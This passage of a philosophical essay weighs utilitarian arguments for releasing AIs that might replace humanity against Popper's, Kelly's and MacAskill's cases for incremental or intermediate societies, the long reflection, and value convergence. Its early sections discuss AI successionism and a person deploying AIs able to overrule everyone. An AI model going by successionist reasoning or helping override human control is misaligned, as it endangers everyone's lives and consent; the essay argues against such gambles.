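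People also disagree about who counts as an heir. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist whom Hendrycks counts among the accelerationists, regards succession to AI as inevitable and thinks we shouldn't resist it. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" obscures a larger group, who want posthumans to take over from our species but insist that they be transformed versions of ourselves. Someone in that group might see little value in a galaxy of happy AIs with no connection to us, whereas a total utilitarian would value their happiness just as much without that connection.

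One commenter in the *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* thread complains that Hendrycks rejects this impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, and says slave owners would have disliked them too. That is a fair warning against trusting our intuitions when our own interests are at stake. But impartiality required slave owners to stop harming people who already existed, whereas here it requires existing people to accept the risk of death for the sake of minds that may never exist. A person can be impartial among everyone alive and still reject the second requirement.

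Hendrycks would replace impartiality with "eigenism", the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. A parent may then care far more about their child than about a stranger, and humanity can give AIs moral consideration without letting them replace us. Another commenter objects that people often feel closer to those of their own sex or nation, and that a table in the paper on eigenism gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. Eigenism also has a problem with large numbers, because if we simply add up weighted wellbeing, 10³⁸ AIs outweigh eight billion people unless each AI counts for less than about 10⁻²⁸ as much as a person.

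### What might hold a utilitarian back

Many utilitarians would say they would never gamble with everyone's lives, whatever the result of a calculation like this. They think people usually do more good by respecting rights, keeping promises and allowing for the chance they are wrong than by working out the consequences of each act. That advice is good in everyday life, but it was not meant for a choice with 10³⁸ lives a century at stake.

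A right not to be killed deliberately could be absolute, but it wouldn't apply to the utilitarians in Hendrycks's example, who risk killing people without intending to. An absolute right against being put at risk would forbid driving to work, so most people who believe in rights allow enough good to outweigh a risk. Even if we count each killing as the loss of a billion lives, eight billion killings count as 8 × 10¹⁸ lives, which is less than the number lost to a billionth of a second of delay on Bostrom's larger estimate.

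Promises have a different weakness. A utilitarian at an AI company might promise to respect the result of any vote, and would normally keep the promise because breaking it would lose the trust of others. But someone who had just released an AI that could overrule everybody would no longer need that trust. A better reason to be reliable applies much earlier. People who expect utilitarians to break their word as soon as it matters will keep them away from powerful AI and refuse to share the universe with them, even though sharing could give the utilitarians nearly everything they want without a fight. This is a good reason to become someone who keeps promises without recalculating whether it's worth it, but it doesn't restrain a person who only pretends to be like that.

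Moral uncertainty may not help either. Consider a utilitarian who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong to risk everyone's lives without their consent. If they weigh each view by how much would be at stake if it were true, the total view will probably outweigh this doubt. The doubt would restrain them more if they gave each view a share of influence and imagined delegates bargaining on its behalf, since the delegates for the 10% view would presumably use all their influence to prevent the gamble.

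Distrust of one's own reasoning is harder to dismiss. Suppose that in one case out of 100, the AIs someone could release really would create the best feasible future, and in the other 99 they would destroy everything. This person recognises a good case 95% of the time and mistakes a bad case for a good one 10% of the time. When they feel sure that they have found a good case, the probability that they are right is only

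0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

The risk is higher if several people could each act alone. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking the same bad case for a good one, the chance that at least one of them releases the AIs is about 65%.

Raising the stakes doesn't weaken this restraint as it weakens the others, because a mistake then loses more value too. The decision depends on how good the future would be if nobody gambled. On these numbers, a utilitarian should hold back if they expect people left to themselves to achieve more than about 9% of the best feasible value. A utilitarian who expects 50% should clearly hold back. One who expects 0.1% should take the gamble, even knowing they are probably wrong, unless they also distrust the reasoning behind their low estimate of a future run by humans.

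## Aiming for an intermediate society instead of a final one

Only people who think they know what the best future contains have a reason to gamble everyone's lives on it. A society that doesn't know can deal with its most urgent problems one at a time and leave the distant future to later generations, or it can try to become a society able to work out what to aim for and then get there. MacAskill recommends the second option in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), where he defines a viatopia as an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future looks like.

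These plans differ in what they would do with the empty galaxies within our reach. A convinced hedonist would fill them with hedonium as soon as the probes were ready. Someone who solves urgent problems one at a time would hardly think about them, since nobody there needs help. MacAskill would leave them alone for now but try to keep them available for later generations to use for whatever they decide is best.

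### Popper's case against blueprints

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacks what he calls utopian engineering. A utopian engineer reasons that nobody can act rationally without an aim, so we must decide on the ideal society before taking any practical steps. Popper finds this reasoning attractive and therefore dangerous. He prefers piecemeal engineering, in which people look for a society's worst evils and fight them by reforming one institution at a time.

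One of his reasons is that people learn from a mistake only if they can tell which mistake they made. Suppose a government introduces ten reforms at once, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is only about 35%, and if things go badly, any of 1,023 combinations of failures could be the cause. If the government introduces only unemployment insurance, it will soon find out whether the scheme works, and can repeal it if it doesn't.

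Rebuilding a whole society also hurts many people, who will complain. Popper argues that rulers who want to complete the plan have to ignore or suppress most of these complaints, and so lose the information they need to judge whether it is failing. The work will probably take longer than the rulers' lifetimes, and if their successors prefer a different ideal, the people who suffered for the first one suffered for nothing. Because Popper sees no rational method for deciding which ideal is right, he expects rival utopians to use force against each other.

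He thinks it is easier for people to agree about evils such as hunger and disease. He also thinks people have a direct moral duty to relieve suffering but no similar duty to make those who are already doing well happier. If he is right, nobody is obliged to fill an empty galaxy with happy beings.

The history of communism seems to support Popper. According to Shepherd Express' *Reds*, a review of Paul Mason's history of the movement, Lenin refused to help when famine struck his home district in 1892, because he regarded death and devastation as means of advancing the revolution. But the same history also poses a problem for MacAskill. Marx expected the revolution to lead to temporary regimes, during which the state would wither away as people took responsibility for their own lives. He declined to describe the society that would follow in detail, and McManus (2026) recalls in *Utopia and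 the socialist imagination* that he mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future. Communist rule was therefore meant to be an intermediate stage without much of a blueprint, and Mason thinks that Lenin turned it into a ruthless project of state power. Anyone who proposes a new intermediate stage needs to explain what would stop its rulers from making it permanent.

MacAskill's argument against utopianism rests mostly on past ideas of utopia. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have described perfect societies that look quite dystopian to us, and every generation has felt sure that it knew what perfection was. He argues that we are probably no better placed, so our more enlightened descendants would find our utopias abhorrent too. One weak point is the assumption that our descendants will be more enlightened. In *Convergence and Compromise*, also published by Forethought,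 Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that modern values shaped our judgement, so we would naturally prefer them to older ones. Plato might have found our society just as dystopian. But a weaker version of the argument survives. If we and Plato disagree about perfection, at least one of us is wrong, so confidence is poor evidence of having found the right ideal.

### Kelly's protopia

The futurist Kevin Kelly coined "protopia" in 2011 for a future slightly better than the present. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) describes a society that improves by perhaps 1% or 2% a year and never reaches a final state. Every successful invention solves one problem and creates others. Ships lead to shipwrecks, and cheap food leads to obesity. Kelly expects AI to cause the greatest problems we have ever had. He thinks the cycle is still worthwhile because each round gives people a few more choices. Three hundred years ago,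 most people could only be farmers or farmers' wives, or perhaps blacksmiths or bakers. Hundreds of millions now leave their farms for cities where they can be drivers, chefs or web designers.

Kelly considers utopia impossible because people need new problems to push them forward, and undesirable because it would be boring and one person's utopia would be another's prison. These are reasonable objections to a society with no problems, but the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would still have science to do and disputes to settle. Hedonium wouldn't be bored either, since its designers would leave boredom out. The prison objection applies more widely, because it counts against imposing any single ideal on people who don't share it.

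A protopian society that improves by 1% a year would be 2.7 times as good after a century and about 21,000 times as good after a millennium. At that rate, one star's worth of value would become 10²² stars' worth in roughly 5,100 years. Growth couldn't continue like this, because even light takes millions of years to reach most other galaxies. Still, slowness is a poor objection to protopia, because modest annual improvements aren't slow by cosmic standards.

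MacAskill objects that people who solve problems one at a time have no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. He expects this to happen during the transition to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything. We would then have to decide whether to hurry, so that we can cure diseases and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He worries that without a view of where society should go, we might sacrifice humanity's long-term flourishing for short-term benefits.

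Suppose a society has to choose between two paths and can't switch later. On one, life improves by 2% a year until it is ten times as good as today, and then stops improving. On the other, it improves by 1% a year without limit. The faster path reaches its ceiling after about 116 years, and the slower path catches up after 231 years and stays ahead. Someone who asked only which path would make next year better would choose the wrong one.

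Kelly has an answer to this, because he also tells us to increase our options at every turn and avoid decreasing them. He could reject the faster path because it closes off the slower one. His protopia therefore gives more direction than MacAskill's description suggests. A commenter on MacAskill's essay asked when the two approaches would ever lead to different actions, since protopians presumably also want wealth, knowledge and peace.

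They differ most clearly when the next step is irreversible. Popper's method relies on correcting mistakes afterwards, as a government can do by repealing an insurance scheme. Nobody can recall probes that left years ago at close to the speed of light, so someone has to think about the intended final outcome before the first trial.

### What a viatopia would contain

MacAskill thinks we can often recognise a good waystation without knowing where we are ultimately going. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that an education will be useful, and people lost in the wilderness know they should climb to higher ground. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth.

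A society might have primary goods too. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological ability, very low levels of catastrophic risk, the ability to gain from trade, and the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition. These wouldn't be enough on their own, because a rich and peaceful society could still head in a bad direction. So he adds that it should:

- keep a wide variety of futures possible
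- encourage people to reflect on their values, and help them to do so
- organise public debate so that better arguments win in the long run
- make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value as fully as possible
- be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some entries may not be useful for every aim. A monastic community has little use for material abundance, though it could leave its share unused. Abstaining wouldn't be enough for people who want the universe to stay untouched, because others could still use the technology to settle other galaxies. The binding agreements that help people gain from trade also make extortion easier.

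The last condition conflicts with the first. To protect open debate for thousands of years, a society must make it very hard to abolish, which means closing off some futures to keep the others open. This seems acceptable if the closed-off futures are mostly tyrannies. But the founders of a viatopia then have to judge which futures are bad, and they could be wrong about that too.

### The long reflection and the cost of waiting

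Before MacAskill introduced viatopia, he and Ord promoted the long reflection, the safe period of moral debate that one critic of the hedonium shockwave also favoured. MacAskill now regards it as one version of viatopia. A society that let different groups pursue different ideals could also be a viatopia, as long as it could still reach a near-best future.

As in Bostrom's argument about delay, waiting loses few resources, and the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime matters much more. The table again assumes that our supercluster is usable for a billion years.

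| Length of reflection | Lost through delay | Chance of catastrophe at one in a million a year | Chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |

A long reflection therefore requires low risk. A society that faced a one-in-10,000 risk of destruction each year would probably not survive 10,000 years of reflection. The reflection could be much shorter if people had superintelligent help, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

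Keeping options open has other drawbacks. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests preventing autocracy after the arrival of advanced AI, delaying decisions about who governs space, making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and trying to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would improve extremely fast. He concedes that some of his proposals may conflict with reducing existential risk. Slowing progress to allow time for reflection would also delay cures, so people who might have lived would die.

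Temporary arrangements could lapse while they are still needed. Suppose governments ban the launch of self-copying probes but must renew the ban every 30 years, and each renewal has a 95% chance of success. The ban has about a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals. A permanent ban would avoid this danger but be harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

Such a ban also needs enforcement. Because the probes copy themselves, a single successful launch could determine what happens to many galaxies, so somebody would have to watch everyone who might be able to build one. An authority that could do this for thousands of years would be the kind of concentrated power that Popper feared and that MacAskill wants to prevent. It isn't obvious that any institution can be strong enough to keep the options open without also being able to choose among them.

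Waiting also favors some moral views over others. People can still turn an empty galaxy into hedonium later, but settling it would be very hard to undo. During the reflection, environmentalists who want space left alone get what they want, while everyone else has only a promise of getting what they want later. A total utilitarian should accept a delay of 10,000 years because it loses so little value. Someone who hopes to see other worlds in their own lifetime has more reason to object.

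### Whether people would come to agree

A long reflection would be most useful if people came out of it with the same view and acted on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. They expect today's agreement about goods such as health and wealth to break down as technology advances, and they say some of it results only from pressure to conform. Their example is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president reported a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

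People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they go. But if their directions differ by ten degrees, they will be 17 miles apart after 100 miles. With advanced technology, people could also redesign their own minds or consult AI advisers with very different training, which would give their moral views many more ways to diverge.

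The comparison explains why present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it doesn't show that people would move apart, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Mathematicians can begin with opposite hunches about a conjecture and end up accepting the same proof. People who disagree about convergence mostly disagree about whether ethics has anything that works like a proof.

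Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that past moral progress, such as the widespread rejection of slavery and acceptance of democracy, does not guarantee further progress, because it may have depended on accidents of history. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic. Past progress also relied heavily on people who could campaign for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could design digital minds that never complained even if their lives were worse than they should be. A society could therefore continue to correct injustices whose victims protest and never notice the others.

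Even if people agreed, they might not act differently. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would rather spend the money on strangers. Most of us would still buy the present. Other people might let their AI advisers question everything except something such as their religion, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

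Which of these problems is worse depends partly on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, careful thinkers could converge on them, but the facts may be so strange that people don't want to act on them, or would rather not learn them. If there aren't, and what is right for each person depends on their own preferences, motivation is less of a problem but agreement is less likely. Utilitarians, for example, disagree about which experience would be best to copy.

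A more hopeful argument is that people will become more generous as they grow richer, because their selfish wants are easier to satisfy, but the evidence so far is discouraging. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. This may understate their generosity, since some intend to give much more when they die. But if everyone accepted the right linear view and devoted only 6% of all resources to it, the future would achieve little more than 6% of its possible value, unless their other spending also produced a lot of value.

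Patience might help altruists more than persuasion does. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 2% a year while everyone else's grows at 1%. They would own half of everything after about 470 years. A long reflection might give them enough time. But people can also be patient because they hold a misguided ideology or want to own more galaxies, so saving might favor patient people in general rather than altruists in particular.

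If people don't converge, a long reflection that depends on consensus will fail. A viatopia may still succeed, because its members could trade, for example by dividing the galaxies between them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter called the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself", arguing that even enlightened people can't agree on anything significant. This is a good objection to making consensus the goal, but a weaker one to viatopia. Viatopia would still require people to agree to wait, though, and another reader doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down before companies made irreversible changes.

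### Whether people need a picture of utopia

Because motivation is so weak, an intermediate society may sound too dull to inspire anyone. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that besides averting an apocalypse, we need visions of utopia. Stephen Cave works at the University of Cambridge and wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. Its essays don't represent Google's official view. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, Cave proposes a pragmatic utopianism that combines humility with hope. He argues that if artificial general intelligence is going to transform society, we must decide which transformations we want.

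Cave and MacAskill disagree partly about words. MacAskill uses "utopianism" for the belief that we should work out an ideal final state and aim for it, which leaves little room for a humble version. Cave wants AI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing, and a viatopia also consists largely of conditions. But Cave thinks we need visions of a good society, whereas MacAskill intends his plan to work for people who have none. McManus, who is closer to Cave, thinks that utopians at their best offer "hope without guarantees", which avoids both blind optimism and resignation.

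Other writers distrust such visions altogether. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* contrasts people who think catastrophe might lead to something greater, and so fear going too slowly, with people who learned from the catastrophes of the twentieth century to be suspicious of magnificent futures. Cave evidently hopes to learn the same lesson while keeping the visions.

This has some merit, because people can't easily reflect on what would be best without examples to compare. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves use a fairly detailed picture of common-sense utopia to test moral views. Several rival pictures would be safer than one, because comparing them would help people notice what each leaves out.

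The danger of a vivid utopia is that people become attached to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting whatever is best from wanting a particular thing that one believes is best. Someone who fights poverty because they care about the poor might not switch to another cause even if they learned that it did more good. A vivid utopia is likely to attract people who are motivated in this way and won't easily change course. A viatopia needs at least some people who will change course when they learn that a different goal is better.

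### Whether maximisation comes back

MacAskill's definition still refers to a near-best future, which must have at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. Someone who thinks we have no duty to maximise value might suspect that aiming for viatopia only postpones the demand to maximise it. A society could reach common-sense utopia, think about its values for a long time and be content to stay where it is. On a linear view, that society is on track for a tiny fraction of the possible value, so it isn't a viatopia.

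The answer depends on which moral view is right. If value has a low limit, common-sense utopia might be near-best, and the contented society has already succeeded. MacAskill's definition allows for this, since it leaves open what a near-best future looks like. It also doesn't require anyone to act on a linear view now, break promises or risk lives. But it still involves maximisation to the extent that its standard for an intermediate society is how well that society leads to the best outcomes.

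This matters when people have to choose between two intermediate societies. Suppose the first has a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. The second has a 10% chance of the best feasible future, an 89% chance of common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of extinction. On a linear view, the first is worth 0.6 and the second barely more than 0.1. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the second is worth

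0.1 + (0.89 × 0.8) ≈ 0.81,

so it is better. The first society seems to be more "on track" for a near-best future, but it fails the requirement of very low catastrophic risk. MacAskill presents that requirement as part of a provisional illustration, so it is unclear whether it could overrule the definition. If it couldn't, someone might defend a dangerous gamble as the way to reach a viatopia. If it could, then safety has a weight of its own. Either way, people can't entirely postpone the question of how to compare moral views, because they need an answer to choose the waystation.

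It is also unclear how likely success must be for a society to count as on track. MacAskill estimates that the future is worth at most 10% of what it could be in expectation, if humanity survives. If we leave out futures worse than extinction, as his estimate does, the chance of a near-best future can't be more than

0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%,

because a higher chance would by itself raise the expected value above 10%. By his own estimate, then, our society is probably not on track in any ordinary sense, and a viatopia would have to be very different from it.

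Someone who rejects maximisation could keep the rest of the proposal but aim for a society on track for a future its members would still endorse after careful reflection. The contented society would then count as a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill would presumably object that people who can edit their own preferences could learn to endorse almost anything. This objection is a reason to include conditions on how people reflect, which viatopia has anyway, but it doesn't show that only a near-best future is acceptable.

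### Markets and selection

One commenter on MacAskill's essay thinks markets may be the best path to a viatopia. Nobody would have to define the best future, because it would emerge from what people buy and sell. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating the market and tax activities that harm others. The commenter relies on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which they take to imply that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

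Another commenter replied that the theorems don't imply this. Under the first theorem, such a market reaches an outcome in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion could meet that condition. Under the second, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, but only after the right redistribution of wealth, which may have to be enormous. The first commenter agreed that redistribution is important and suggested that existing political institutions might be able to handle it.

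Markets could be a large part of a viatopia, but not all of it. In an ordinary market, the million galaxy owners all buy simulations of themselves, although they would be far better off if they all paid for consensium. Governments could correct this with taxes and subsidies, but they would first need to know which shared goods people value, and finding that out requires the kind of reflection and public debate that MacAskill recommends. Markets also leave out animals and minds that don't exist yet, because they have no money to spend.

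The same commenter suggested an evolutionary approach. Many types of civilisation would coexist and change, and some mechanism would make those with more welfare more likely to spread. Welfare should then rise in the long run. But someone would have to decide what counts as welfare to build the mechanism, and then maintain it against civilisations that grew faster by evading it. Moorhouse and MacAskill list uncontrolled evolution among the ways humanity might fail to reach a good future even if almost everyone had the right values.

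### Whether to stop revising

MacAskill describes viatopia as a waystation, which suggests that society will leave it one day. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether we should aim for viatopia "all the way down", so that society never settles on a final answer to how to live. The reader worried that people might otherwise leave a viatopia for a vision that seemed excellent to them but was really a narrow and pitiable end state. SJ Beard, an existential risk researcher, similarly suggests in Existential Hope's podcast episode *Can you build a great future by just being a good person?* that aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous, and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire.

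Permanent revision has risks as well, because a society that has found the right aims could lose them. Suppose that in each century, a society with the right aims has a 1% chance of abandoning them, and one with the wrong aims has a 4% chance of correcting them. In the long run it will have the right aims

0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 80%

of the time. If it could fix its aims for ever, it should do so only if it was more than 80% sure that they were right. If corrections were as rare as errors, the threshold would fall to 50%. So the case for endless revision depends on later generations being better at finding mistakes than at making them, which is what MacAskill's conditions on reflection and debate are meant to ensure.

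A society can't keep every option open for ever, since resources that it never uses produce nothing, but it could commit them gradually. Suppose it waits until it is fairly confident, and then every million years devotes 1% of its remaining galaxies to whatever seems best at the time. After 100 million years it would still have 37% of them in reserve. If it discovered only then that everything it had built was worthless, a linear theorist would say that it was too late for a mostly-great future, which requires at least half of the possible value. The society would have needed to discover the mistake within about 69 million years.
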